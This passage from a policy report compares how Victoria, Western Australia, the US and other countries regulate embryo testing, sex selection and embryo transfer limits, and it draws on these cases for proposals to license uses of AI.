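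In the move, the law dropped VARTA's duty to educate the public and its service for putting donors in touch with the people conceived from their eggs or sperm, according to the Parliament of Victoria's *Health Legislation Amendment (Regulatory Reform) Bill 2024* (2024). A new registrar took over the donor records. In *Families left behind after VARTA dissolution*, a speech to the state's upper house, Payne (2025) asked the health minister to ensure that donor-conceived children and their parents would no longer be left behind.

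The department did, however, gain the enforcement powers that the HFEA has been requesting since 2023. It can order a clinic to fix a problem, prohibit a particular activity, issue fines for certain offences, or accept a legally binding promise to improve. A regulator can therefore have moderate sanctions without being independent of government, and independence has not helped the HFEA get them.

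Victoria's health department had limited power over clinic registration, which soon became a problem under the new arrangement. In mid-2025 the public learned that a clinic in Queensland and another in Victoria had each transferred the wrong embryo. Australia's health ministers commissioned a rapid review, which found that the fertility industry's own accreditation scheme was inadequate. Yet under Victorian law the department had to register any clinic the scheme had accredited, and it could suspend such a clinic but not cancel its registration, as a government member explained in the debate on the Parliament of Victoria's *Health Legislation Amendment (Regulatory Reform) Bill 2026* (2026).

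These errors can't fairly be blamed on VARTA's abolition, because VARTA had no authority in Queensland and the link between registration and industry accreditation seems to date from the lighter system of 2010. The episode is better evidence of what happens when a regulator has to accept an industry body's judgement.

The 2026 bill would let the department refuse registrations and the health minister cancel them, and would require clinics to renew every three years. The Premier of Victoria's *Stronger Protections for Victorians Accessing IVF* (2026) says that a national health safety commission will take over accreditation. Clinics have until December 2028 to move to the new scheme, according to the Parliament of Victoria debate. None of these changes would restore central approval of embryo tests.

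Western Australia kept a stricter system. Its Reproductive Technology Council must approve embryo tests in advance and be satisfied that there is a significant risk of a serious genetic abnormality, according to the council's *PGT applications to RTC Guidelines for clinics* (2024). In December 2025, the state passed a replacement law that takes effect in mid-2027.

### Lists, agencies and defaults

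The table compares these systems with the UK's. Few countries have ruled directly on PGT-P, so most entries on it are interpretations of general rules.

| Country | Who decides on a test | What they approve | PGT-P | Sex selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | HFEA committee | Condition | Illegal, according to the HFEA | Medical reasons only |
| Netherlands | Maastricht hospital, advised by a national committee | Condition, then patient | Unlikely to qualify | Medical reasons only |
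| Germany | State-level ethics commission | Patient | Unlikely to qualify | Medical reasons only |
| France | Regional prenatal diagnosis centre | Patient | Unlikely to qualify | Medical reasons only |
| Belgium | Fertility and genetics centres | No outside approval of tests; state recognises clinics | Seems lawful for disease | Medical reasons only |
| Italy | Clinic | No outside approval of tests | Possibly lawful for disease | Medical reasons only |
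| Spain | Clinic; national commission in uncertain cases | Patient, in uncertain cases | Possibly lawful for disease | Medical reasons only |
| Switzerland | Clinic | No outside approval of tests; state licenses clinics | Unlikely to qualify | Medical reasons only |
| India | Clinic, within a statutory list | No outside approval of tests; state registers clinics | Unlikely to qualify | Medical reasons only |
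| Japan | Professional society | Patient | Outside the society's guideline | Medical reasons only, by guideline |
| Canada | Clinic | No federal approval of tests | No specific federal ban | Medical reasons only |
| Victoria, Australia | Clinic; Patient Review Panel for some sex selection | Patient, for some sex selection | Unclear | Medical reasons, or with the panel's approval |

A country can limit the uses of embryo testing without having an agency to approve them. India's statute lists the kinds of abnormality that clinics may look for, and the Swiss statute sets out its criteria in some detail, but in both countries the clinic applies the rules. Other places have had an agency but no published list of permitted uses. France has chosen not to publish one, and VARTA, the former regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, had no list. People who propose an "HFEA for AI" are therefore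 asking for both a list and an agency, and a government could adopt either alone.

Whether the law permits or forbids a new technique by default seems to matter more than whether there is an agency. Neither Belgium nor Germany has a national agency that approves embryo tests, but PGT-P seems to be lawful in Belgium, where the law mainly lists what clinics may not do, and unlawful in Germany, where the law forbids everything outside its exceptions.

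Countries also differ in whether an approval covers later patients. In the UK and the Netherlands, later patients can rely on an earlier approval for the same disease, whereas a German couple needs a new decision even if commissions have approved testing for that disease many times. German commissions can consider each family's circumstances, but their workload grows with the number of patients. The workload would grow much faster for AI if every hospital or employer needed separate approval to use the same model for the same purpose.

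All the countries in the table restrict sex selection, whichever model they use, perhaps because the rule is fairly easy to apply. A doctor usually knows whether a family has a sex-linked disease. Deciding whether a disease is "serious" is much harder, and a country that uses the word in its law must also decide whether a committee, a judge or the patient's own doctor will interpret it.

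## What rules apply to embryo selection in the United States?

No federal law in the United States limits what parents may select an embryo for. A couple can choose by sex, disease risk, height or predicted intelligence, as long as a company sells the test and a doctor will transfer the embryo. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, an opinion piece by a critic, says "We don't have rules," which is true of the purposes of selection but not of clinics and laboratories. They must report their success rates, screen donors for infections and meet laboratory standards, and patients can sue them.

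Testing companies use this freedom to different degrees. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), Orchid Health calculates only health risks, Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds eye colour, baldness, acne and left-handedness. CBS News reported in December 2026 that Nucleus says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). The HFEA's approved list is about as long, but no American committee has considered whether the diseases on Nucleus's list are serious.

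Congress has been stricter about editing embryos than about selecting them. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo requires permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and since 2015 Congress has effectively banned it by using annual spending laws to stop the agency from considering applications. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, hopes to see the ban reconsidered. Congress could use spending laws this way because editing already needed FDA permission. Selection doesn't need permission, so limiting it would take a new law.

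### What clinics must report

The main federal law on fertility clinics is the *Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992*. Every clinic must tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, how often its treatments succeed and which embryo laboratories it uses. Clinics do not have to report why anyone chose a particular embryo. If a clinic fails to report, the CDC publishes its name, and the Act provides no other penalty.

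In 2021, 453 clinics reported about 414,000 treatment cycles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight* (2026). Another 48, nearly one in ten, sent no data or did not approve their data for publication. Most clinics want to advertise their success rates, which is probably a stronger reason to report than the law. But competing on success rates also gives clinics a reason to turn away patients who are unlikely to conceive. Journalists whose work the Center for Genetics and Society republished concluded that the law was driving bad practices.

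The Act also required the CDC to design a programme for certifying embryo laboratories, which each state could adopt or ignore. Two private accreditation bodies now certify the laboratories. Congress barred both the CDC and the states from using the programme to exercise "supervision or control over the practice of medicine".

Even the reporting system has fallen behind. The government dismissed CDC fertility researchers in April 2025, which paused the work, and in November 2026 the latest annual report was still the one for 2021. Congress has since told the agency to restore the programme. It also wants figures on how many embryos clinics create in each cycle and what happens to them, including how many they discard. The CDC had not added these figures by late November.

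### Laboratories and donated tissue

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) set standards for the accuracy, reliability and timeliness of medical tests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces them. CLIA does not cover fertilising eggs, growing embryos or freezing them, because these are not diagnostic tests. An American clinic with freezing problems like those at the Homerton in London would have to answer to its private accreditor, and perhaps to a court, but not to CMS.

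It is less clear how far CLIA covers genetic tests on embryos. The Congressional Research Service says it covers all diagnostic tests used in reproductive medicine, but *Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy*, a review article, says that doctors can send samples to a laboratory without a CLIA certificate. Even where CLIA applies, it is mainly about whether a laboratory does its tests properly, so a laboratory could read an embryo's DNA perfectly and still sell a schizophrenia score that predicts very little.

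The FDA regulates eggs, sperm and embryos as human tissue. Clinics and tissue banks that handle them must register, follow rules on screening donors and accept unannounced inspections. These rules are meant to prevent infections, so an inspector can ask whether an egg donor had the right blood tests but not why the recipients chose one embryo over another.

### The FDA's attempt to regulate laboratory tests

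The FDA came closer than any other federal agency to checking whether embryo tests work. Most genetic tests on embryos are designed and used within a single laboratory. The FDA has long held that such tests are medical devices, but for decades it generally chose not to enforce its device rules against them. In May 2024 it issued a rule to phase out this policy of non-enforcement over four years. The rule amended the agency's regulations to make clear that test products are devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory".

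Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck down the whole rule. *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule* (Gonzalez, 2025), written by one of the lawyers on the winning side, quotes his reasoning that Congress had dealt with laboratories through CLIA and given authority over them to CMS, not the FDA. The FDA did not appeal. In the notice that removed the ten words, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the FDA estimated that the country would lose benefits worth about $3.7 billion a year and save about $1.4 billion in costs. The ranges around the two estimates overlap, and both estimates cover all laboratory tests, of which embryo tests are a tiny part.

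The rule might not have changed much for embryo selection. The FDA had planned to spare most tests already on sale from review, and it would have asked whether a new test did what the company claimed, not whether its purpose was acceptable. A reliable test for left-handedness could have passed, if it counted as a medical device. In *Regulation of Polygenic Risk Score*, Park and Cohen expected the FDA's device rules to serve as a stopgap for the riskiest uses of polygenic scores, but thought Congress might eventually have to update the agency's powers. The Texas ruling makes it more likely that Congress will need to do so. An agency that tried to license AI models under a statute written for something else would face a similar risk in court.

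### Doctors and state law

States license doctors and can discipline them for misconduct, such as lying about whose sperm they used. Some states have also passed laws against that kind of fraud. But a medical board usually judges a doctor by what other competent doctors do. If many reputable clinics offer sex selection, a board has little reason to punish a doctor for it. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine announced in December 2025 its conclusion that clinics should not yet offer PGT-P (ASRM, 2025), but that conclusion is not legally binding.

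New York comes closest to reviewing the tests themselves. A laboratory that tests samples from New York patients needs a state permit, and the state health department reviews many laboratory-developed tests before patients there can use them. Like the FDA, though, the department looks at whether a test works.

States' special rules for embryos mostly concern the ones that patients do not use. Louisiana has treated IVF embryos as legal persons since 1986 and forbids intentionally destroying a viable one. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos were children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment until the legislature gave them immunity the following month. No state seems to have adopted anything like the UK's list of permitted purposes, and none appears to have restricted polygenic selection in 2025 or 2026.

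### Suing over a test

Patients can sue for negligence if a clinic or laboratory makes a mistake. The law firm Lieff Cabraser, for example, sued the testing company Natera on behalf of patients who say that contamination ruined whole sets of their embryo samples and that the company concealed it.

A larger group of cases concerns advertising. Berger Montague, another firm that represents patients, has filed proposed class actions in federal courts in New Jersey, Illinois and California against companies that sell PGT-A. The patients say the companies promised, without good evidence, fewer miscarriages and a better chance of a healthy pregnancy. They want back the thousands of dollars each typically spent. More suits followed in 2026, including one in March against Genomic Prediction, which also sells polygenic tests.

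Courts have ruled differently on these claims. In February 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let claims for fraud, breach of warranty and consumer fraud go ahead against Reproductive Genetic Innovations, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fertility Patient Advances Bulk of Genetic Testing False-Ad Suit* (2026). That summer a Colorado judge dismissed a similar suit against a chain of clinics. Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims* explains that none of the women had claimed her own test was inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy. The women asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that this burden was "scientifically and practically impossible to satisfy", according to Mealey's *Women Ask Judge To Reconsider Order Dismissing Suit Alleging Faulty Embryo Tests* (2026). They have a point, because a clinic will probably never transfer an embryo that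 a test wrongly labels abnormal, so nobody will find out that it could have become a healthy baby.

It would be even harder to prove that a polygenic test was wrong about a particular child. A company that put a child's risk of diabetes at 2% was not necessarily wrong if the child develops it. Patients might do better to challenge the advertising, since a court can compare a company's general claims with the research. In September 2026 the advertising industry's own watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated how accurately it could predict disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog has no legal power over companies, but it can refer a case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has that power. The FTC does not seem to have brought a public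 case against any company over polygenic embryo tests.

### One polygenic test, from laboratory to patient

Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a blog post sympathetic to the technology, describes one way parents can choose an embryo by predicted IQ. Genomic Prediction tests the embryos, and the parents then forward the raw data to Nucleus, which calculates the scores. The two companies announced a partnership in June 2025.

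| Step | Public body with a role | What it can check | Could it stop selection by IQ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic creates embryos and takes cells from them | State medical board; FDA | The doctor's conduct; infection control | No |
| Genomic Prediction reads the DNA | CMS; New York's health department for patients there | The quality of the laboratory's work; in New York, often the test too | Only if the laboratory or test fell short |
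| The parents send the data to Nucleus | None | Nothing | No |
| Nucleus calculates and sells the scores | FTC; state attorneys general | Whether the advertising is deceptive | Only by acting against false claims |
| A doctor transfers the chosen embryo | State medical board | The doctor's conduct | Very unlikely |
| The clinic reports the result | CDC | Success rates | No |

Several public bodies could intervene if somebody did the work badly or lied about it, but none could object simply because the couple was selecting for IQ. The FDA might have had a role in the second step if its rule had survived. Forwarding the file is part of how the American companies sell the service, while in the UK the HFEA is trying to stop it. Only private parties could refuse the couple because of what they want. Either company could decline to provide the score, or the doctor could decline to transfer the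 embryo.

### Why Congress has left selection alone

Any federal law on choosing embryos would also have to address the embryos that are not chosen, which brings in abortion politics. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objects that screening is largely unregulated and quotes a writer who says that embryo screening "prevents disease by killing the patient". People who support IVF but distrust embryo IQ scores may not want to raise the subject in Congress alongside people who hold that view. Opponents of discarding embryos may also be reluctant to pass a law that licenses the practice. Some disability rights advocates object to screening on different grounds. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Designer Babies* (2024), they attribute much of the harm of disability to discrimination and don't regard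 disability as something to prevent.

The federal government also gave up its usual way of influencing medical research, which is to attach ethical conditions to grants. The ethics board that proposed the 14-day limit in 1979 lapsed the following year. Federal rules still required such a board to review IVF research before the government could fund it, so the government funded none until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Since 1996 Congress has barred the federal health department from paying to create embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. American clinics and companies developed embryo testing largely with private money.

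Patients usually pay for the tests themselves. Orchid charges around $12,500 for five embryos, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. An insurer or public health service paying for thousands of tests would probably ask for evidence that they worked, but a couple in the middle of an IVF cycle has neither the time nor the bargaining power to do that. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to find ways to make IVF cheaper and more accessible. The order set no limits on embryo selection.

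The Constitution is a less certain obstacle. In 1942 the Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right when it struck down an Oklahoma law on sterilising criminals. The legal scholar John Robertson later argued that reproductive freedom should generally cover selecting embryos. The Supreme Court has never ruled on that argument, which became harder to win after the court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Congress probably has the power that Canada's Parliament lacked, because clinics and laboratories do business across state lines. A ban on selecting embryos for certain purposes would still face a long court fight, which gives legislators another reason not to legislate.

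### The case for leaving the choice to parents

A couple who have five embryos and want one child must choose among them. If they can't use a genetic score, they will probably rely on an embryologist's opinion of which embryo looks best, and it is hard to see why that is more ethical. Defenders of the American approach think the decision belongs to the people who will carry and bring up the child. They can also point out that American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century because officials believed they knew who should have children. A couple choosing among their own embryos coerces nobody, and a country without a list of approved conditions avoids the stigma that critics see in the UK's list.

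This freedom also has practical benefits. The Whitakers had to travel to Chicago for the tissue matching the HFEA had refused them. American couples with a very rare disease in the family do not have to wait for a committee to approve a test. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor in Oregon, worries that ranking embryos could lead society to prefer certain kinds of children, but she regards testing as the patients' "prerogative" and says she won't stop them. Many doctors who would never recommend such a test could reasonably take the same position.

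This is a strong argument against a list of permitted purposes, although its defenders give little weight to effects beyond the family, such as stigma or an advantage for people who can pay. It does little to justify letting companies sell unchecked predictions, because parents who choose an embryo based on an exaggerated IQ score have not made the informed choice that defenders want to protect. Congress could require companies to prove that their predictions are accurate before selling them, and still let parents select for whatever they like.

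## Do US clinics and companies follow professional guidelines?

American fertility clinics now largely follow their profession's advice on how many embryos to transfer, and IVF twins are about as rare in the US as in the UK. The profession relaxed its advice on sex selection while more and more clinics offered the service. Companies still sell polygenic testing (PGT-P), which the profession says clinics should not offer. No federal law limits what parents may select for, so these guidelines are the closest thing the US has to a national policy.

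### What ASRM and SART can do

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) is a professional society whose committees publish opinions on fertility treatment. The members of its affiliate, the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), are clinics rather than individuals. SART collects data on more than 95% of US IVF cycles, according to ASRM's *Group Spotlight* (2026). Neither body can license, fine or close a clinic.

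ASRM's opinions are only advice, and usually include a disclaimer that doctors may reasonably do something else. SART's membership terms are stricter. Diego, Pipia and colleagues list the main ones in *SART Member Clinics and Non-SART Member Clinics*. A member must use an accredited laboratory, reach a minimum standard of success, and follow SART's policies on advertising and embryo transfer. Their list does not include following ASRM's ethics opinions. A clinic can therefore apparently offer polygenic tests without risking its membership, although it would risk it by routinely transferring too many embryos.

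SART may audit a clinic whose rate of multiple pregnancies is well above average, and may expel it if it persistently breaks the rules, according to ASRM's *Guidance on the limits to the number of embryos to transfer* (2021). Expulsion can be expensive. SART says many insurers pay for treatment only at member clinics, and an ASRM spokesman once said that some of the insurance fertility doctors need is available only to ASRM members (Progress Educational Trust). Losing insurers' payments for treatment matters less to a clinic whose patients all pay for themselves.

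Many US fertility clinics don't belong to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART). Of the 496 clinics that Diego and colleagues counted in 2021, 361 were members, and another 88 were not members but reported their results to the government. Because SART's members carry out nearly all treatment cycles, most of the non-members must be small.

### The octuplets case

ASRM's best-known expulsion was that of Michael Kamrava, whose patient Nadya Suleman gave birth to octuplets in California in January 2009. Suleman was 33 and already had six children by IVF. ASRM's guidelines recommended transferring no more than two embryos to a woman of her age. Early reports said that Kamrava had transferred six, but the number was later given as 12.

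ASRM expelled Kamrava that September. He had transferred at least seven embryos to a woman in her late forties, using eggs from a donor in her twenties, and she became pregnant with quadruplets. The expulsion did not stop him from practising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor who treated octuplets mom ejected from Society of Reproductive Medicine*. ASRM's spokesman, Sean Tipton, said that such expulsions were uncommon but would not say how many there had been, according to American Medical News' *Fertility doctors tighten guidelines in wake of "octomom" controversy* (2009). Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether few doctors broke the guidelines or ASRM rarely punished those who did. In *A new line from the fertility industry*, Reynolds (2009) accused ASRM of failing for years to discipline "flagrant violators".

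California's medical board revoked Kamrava's licence from 1 July 2011, three years after the transfer, rejecting a judge's suggestion of probation. The board stressed that the case involved three patients, including a woman whose abnormal test result he had failed to flag and who turned out to have ovarian cancer. The board had revoked only nine licences for gross negligence in the previous financial year, in a state with 122,000 licensed doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California medical board revokes license of ‘Octomom’ doctor*. A board that revokes so few licences seems unlikely to act against a doctor who transferred three embryos instead of two.

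After the octuplets, ASRM's executive director, Robert Rebar, said it was time to explore turning the society's standards into law to give them "additional regulatory teeth". Some prominent members objected. James Grifo, who ran New York University's fertility centre, called the idea "ridiculous", and Samuel Wood, a Californian doctor, said it would stop doctors from tailoring treatment to the patient. At least three states considered bills on IVF clinics in 2009, but none had passed by November.

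In May 2026, Tennessee made SART membership a condition of the state certification that IVF clinics need. According to ASRM (2026), the law followed the sudden closure of a Nashville clinic in 2024, which left patients unsure what would happen to their embryos, and a 2025 bill that would have banned genetic testing for embryo selection. ASRM hired a lobbyist, the bill failed, and ASRM offered its sponsor a milder one that relied on SART's standards. ASRM says it is not seeking such laws elsewhere but would offer this one to other states that want to regulate. The law gives SART's rules the force that Rebar wanted, but it also gives an association of clinics a say in which clinics may operate.

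### The number of embryos transferred

Transferring two or three embryos at once raises the chance that at least one will implant, but it also leads to more twins and triplets. These babies are more likely to be born early or to die, and their mothers face greater risks too. Regulators and professional bodies in the UK and the US have tried to reduce multiple births, which is the closest the two systems have come to a shared goal.

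ASRM adopted its first limits on the number of embryos transferred in 1997 and has tightened them several times. In 1999 it advised transferring two embryos to women under 35 with a good chance of pregnancy and three to those with a poorer chance. The 2006 revision set a maximum of two for all women under 35, according to Mother Jones' *Medical Groups Recommend the Transfer of Fewer Embryos in Fertility Treatments* (2006). By 2009 the limit for women under 35 with a good prognosis was one, if the embryo had grown for five or six days. A 2017 revision, summarised in MDedge's *Guidance on Limits on Number of Embryos to Transfer*, recommended transferring only one embryo at any age if a test had found its chromosomes normal. The current limits, from 2021, still allow more untested embryos for older women than for younger women, and a doctor can exceed the limits by recording the reason.

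In the UK, the HFEA started its One at a Time campaign in 2007, when about a quarter of IVF births were multiple births (HFEA's *Our campaign to reduce multiple births*). It introduced a target for clinics in 2009. Much of this effort was persuasion, aimed at patients as well as professionals, so the UK relied on advice as well as law, which makes the contrast with the US less sharp.

The table shows the share of IVF births that were multiple births. The American figures come from ASRM and SART, except those for 2006, which are SART data quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New Data Confirm the Need to Regulate the US Assisted Reproduction Industry*. The British figures come from the HFEA.

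| Year | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | No comparable figure | 28% |
| 1998 | Over 30% (twins only) | No comparable figure |
| 2006–07 | 34% (women under 35, own fresh eggs and embryos, 2006) | About 25% (2007) |
| 2014 | 23% (twins only, women under 38) | 14.4% |
| 2017 | 12.4% (twins only, women under 38) | Below 10% for the first time |
| 2018–19 | 9.7% (twins only, 2018) | 6% (2019) |
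| 2024 | 2.6% | 3.2% (preliminary) |

By 2024, the UK and the US had almost the same rate of multiple births from IVF. SART's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026) reports that twins made up about 2.6% of births at its members' clinics that year and triplets 0.04%. The UK rate, from the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026), was slightly higher, but the HFEA has not yet validated it, and the US rate excludes clinics that don't belong to SART. The difference is too small to say that either country did better.

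The UK seems to have reached this level sooner. Its multiple birth rate fell below 10% in 2017, according to the HFEA's *Multiple births in fertility treatment 2019*, whereas twins alone still made up 9.7% of American IVF births in 2018 (ASRM's *Multiple gestation associated with infertility therapy*). The 2014 figures show a much larger gap, but the American one covers only younger women, who are more likely to have twins when a clinic transfers two embryos.

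The US record is also consistent with what ASRM recommended at each stage. While the limit for young women was two embryos, a clinic could follow it and still produce many twins. Births of IVF triplets or more fell by 60% between 1997 and 2009, but in 2006 twins still accounted for 32% of births to women under 35 in the group shown in the table. Twins became much less common after ASRM began to recommend single-embryo transfers. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for regulation of the industry, accepts that these largely voluntary efforts "do seem to have finally made a difference".

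### Was it the guidelines?

Other changes were pushing clinics in the same direction. Transferring only one embryo now lowers the chance of pregnancy from that transfer much less than it used to. In a study of more than 18,000 women, the share of fertilised eggs that grew into usable five- or six-day embryos rose from 48.3% in 2012–2015 to 57.6% in 2017–2021. One of the researchers, Dean Morbeck, said this trade-off had "largely disappeared", according to Focus on Reproduction's *Modern IVF achieves higher success rates with single embryo transfer*.

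Better freezing helped as well, because a couple can keep their second embryo for another attempt instead of using it at once or losing it. Frozen embryos accounted for 24% of UK IVF cycles in 2014 and 48% in 2024, though the HFEA thinks single transfers caused part of this increase. Chromosome testing (PGT-A) also helped. ASRM cites a trial in which transferring one embryo with normal chromosomes led to about as many pregnancies as transferring two untested ones. SART says in *Number of Cycles, Deliveries, and Babies* that testing has allowed more patients to choose a single transfer.

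Patients' finances also affect how many embryos are transferred. A woman who pays thousands of dollars for each attempt has a reason to ask for two embryos at once, and ASRM cites research linking insurance coverage to fewer embryos per transfer and fewer triplets. For the same reason, public funding may have given the UK an early advantage in reducing multiple births. But it cannot explain the latest fall, because multiple births roughly halved between 2019 and 2024 while the share of British IVF cycles paid for by the NHS fell from 35% to 28%.

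ASRM was responding to some of these changes when it revised its limits, so the guidelines may have had less effect than they appear to. For example, the share of successful IVF patients under 38 who had twins fell from 23% to 12.4% between 2014 and 2017, and the 2017 revision can explain only the last part of that decline.

Comparing American clinics in a single year avoids some of these problems, because the clinics all had much the same technology available. *Comparative clinical outcomes of Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Diego, Pipia et al., 2025) uses government data from 2021 to compare SART members, which must follow the transfer limits, with other clinics that reported their results. Members had fewer multiple births in every age group. Among women under 35, 42% of egg collections at member clinics led to the birth of a single, full-term baby of normal weight, compared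 with 30% at the other clinics.

The researchers think SART's oversight is the likely reason. But members also had more live births per egg collection (55% against 46% for women under 35), which a limit on transfers would not produce by itself. SART's other standards may explain this, or better clinics may be more likely to join. The study also leaves out clinics that reported nothing, and does not seem to adjust for patient differences other than age. The study is modest evidence that binding clinics to the limits reduces multiple births.

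The guidelines probably sped up the change, although nobody has measured by how much. Clinics eventually complied with them. SART reports that about 79% of American transfers in 2024 were elective single transfers, in which the patient had more than one embryo available but only one was transferred. In the UK, 84% of transfers that year involved one embryo, but that figure includes cases where there was no second embryo to transfer.

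### Sex selection

Clinics risk losing patients to competitors if they refuse to select a baby's sex, but not if they limit transfers to one embryo. In 1999 ASRM's ethics committee said that sex selection without a medical reason "presents ethical problems". It accepted family balancing in 2001, and later left the decision to each clinic, according to Dame Magazine's *Why Are So Many Parents Picking Their Baby's Sex* (2018). The bioethicist Ruth Macklin called the exception for family balancing "arbitrary".

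*Genetic testing of embryos* (Baruch et al., 2008) surveyed 415 clinics, of which just under half replied. Of those that tested embryos, 42% offered sex selection for non-medical reasons. About half of these offered it in all circumstances, while 41% restricted it to couples who already had a child. The practice was still fairly rare, accounting for about 9% of embryo screenings in 2005, according to the Associated Press' *Half fertility clinics allow parents to pick gender* (2006).

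In the second survey, published in 2018, Capelouto and colleagues telephoned nearly every clinic in the country and found that about 73% offered sex selection, most of them for any reason the patient gave. The rise from 42% understates the change, because the 42% covers only clinics that tested embryos, while the 73% covers all clinics. The same year, Judith Daar, who chaired ASRM's ethics committee, gave Dame Magazine an estimate of 90%. She did not say where her number came from, so the telephone survey is the better guide.

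PGT-A probably made sex selection easier to offer, because many patients can learn the sex of their embryos from it at no extra cost. ASRM's *Use of reproductive technology for sex selection for nonmedical reasons* (2022) recognises this and advises clinics to discuss it with patients before PGT-A. It also notes that most American clinics offer non-medical sex selection.

For most of this period ASRM allowed at least some non-medical sex selection, so clinics that offered it were not necessarily ignoring the guideline. Those that offered it in all circumstances in the first survey do seem to have gone further than family balancing. Once ASRM left the choice to clinics, they could offer it without breaking the guideline. Arguments about parents' freedom may have persuaded ASRM's ethicists, or they may have been reluctant to condemn something that so many members sold. The published record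 does not show which. The clinics in the first survey had little enthusiasm for government rules but strongly supported professional guidelines.

### Polygenic tests

PGT-P has been on sale in the United States since about 2019, when researchers at Genomic Prediction, the first company to offer it, described its first use with patients. Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight followed. ACMG, the American professional body for medical geneticists, wrote in a statement that a small number of commercial laboratories were marketing the test with phrases such as "choice over chance". The Guardian reported in December 2025 that Herasight charged $50,000, about four times Orchid's price for five embryos.

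ASRM took about six years to reach a formal position. In June 2025, its technology committee was still calling polygenic screening (PGT-P) "an exciting addition to the IVF genomics toolkit" in a blog post (ASRM). ASRM's ethics and practice committees then published an opinion in the society's journal in January 2026, concluding that clinics should not offer PGT-P to patients and that it should be confined to research supervised by an ethics board. European societies and the American geneticists had already called its clinical use premature.

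ASRM's opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), is firm about disease but covers traits only briefly. It states that nobody should use PGT-P to choose a child's height, intelligence or eye colour, and that the committees would not discuss such selection because it is outside "the scope of reproductive medicine". A doctor whose patient asks about an IQ score therefore has a clear answer but almost no reasons to give. The opinion also carries the usual disclaimer that it is not "the only approved standard of practice".

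There seem to be no public figures on how many embryos the companies scored before or after the opinion, so outsiders can't tell whether it reduced sales. Federal data on clinics won't show this either. The opinion did not end the market, since Nucleus was still promoting embryo screening in December 2026. It may have slowed the growth in sales if some clinics stopped recommending the test.

Clinics could in principle limit PGT-P more than ASRM has. Every customer of these companies also needs a clinic, and SART's members carry out nearly all American IVF. If they all refused to transfer embryos chosen by score, the companies' customers would have few places to go. But it is easier for a clinic to refuse to sell a test than to turn away a patient who arrives with the results. Paula Amato, the Oregon doctor who said she would not stop patients from testing, sat on the ethics committee that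 helped write the opinion. Her position is compatible with the opinion, which is about what clinics offer, so a patient could use PGT-P without her doctor going against ASRM's advice.

### Why did clinics follow one guideline and not the others?

The three cases differ in several ways that might matter:

| | Transfer limits | Sex selection | PGT-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRM's position | Specific maximum numbers | Left to each clinic | Not outside research |
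| Condition of SART membership | Yes | No | Apparently not |
| Results visible to outsiders | Twins and triplets, within a year or so | No routine figures for each clinic | Disease may take decades to appear |
| Cost to a clinic of restraint | Now small | Lost customers | Possibly lost customers |
| Main seller | Clinics | Clinics | Testing companies |

The last row offers a partial explanation for PGT-P. ASRM can expel a doctor and SART can expel a clinic, but a testing company run by entrepreneurs may have no membership to lose. Other factors seem to matter too, because in the case of sex selection, the profession's own clinics sold it and still abandoned restraint.

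Publishing clinics' results probably helped reduce twin births. A clinic with too many twins stands out in the national figures, and SART can audit it. Yet in 2009 Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society blamed competition over success rates for some of the industry's worst practices, since a clinic can raise its pregnancy rate by transferring more embryos. Patients also still went to Kamrava even though federal records showed his success rates were well below most clinics'. Publishing results seems to discourage bad practice only if they include harms as well as pregnancies.

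It is less clear that clinics had to pay for the harm they caused, since the care of premature twins was mostly paid for by families, hospitals and insurers. Their behavior is better explained by how much they gave up by following the guidelines. Twin births remained common while transferring a single embryo meant a noticeably lower chance of pregnancy, and became rare as that difference shrank. Refusing sex selection never became easier in this way, because patients who want a daughter will not accept a healthy son as an equivalent.

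Clinics plausibly follow a guideline when they lose little by doing so and outsiders can see who breaks it. Three cases from one profession cannot establish this, particularly as the transfer limits had nearly all the conditions that favor compliance at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. SART could test part of this hypothesis by making compliance with ASRM's position on PGT-P a condition of membership. If member clinics then stopped offering the test but patients kept arriving with scores they had bought directly, the guideline's main weakness would be that the sellers are outside the profession. If clinics left SART or quietly kept offering the test, the likelier explanation for noncompliance would be that following the guideline loses them business.

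## Which AI rules already depend on how a system is used?

The European Union, the UK and some AI companies already treat an AI system differently depending on what people use it for. Few of these rules work like an HFEA licence, under which a use is unlawful until a regulator permits it. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, but for most of them the company checks its own system. The arrangement most like an HFEA licence may be a private one, in which the AI company Anthropic decides who can use the less restricted version of one of its models.

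### The tiers of the EU AI Act

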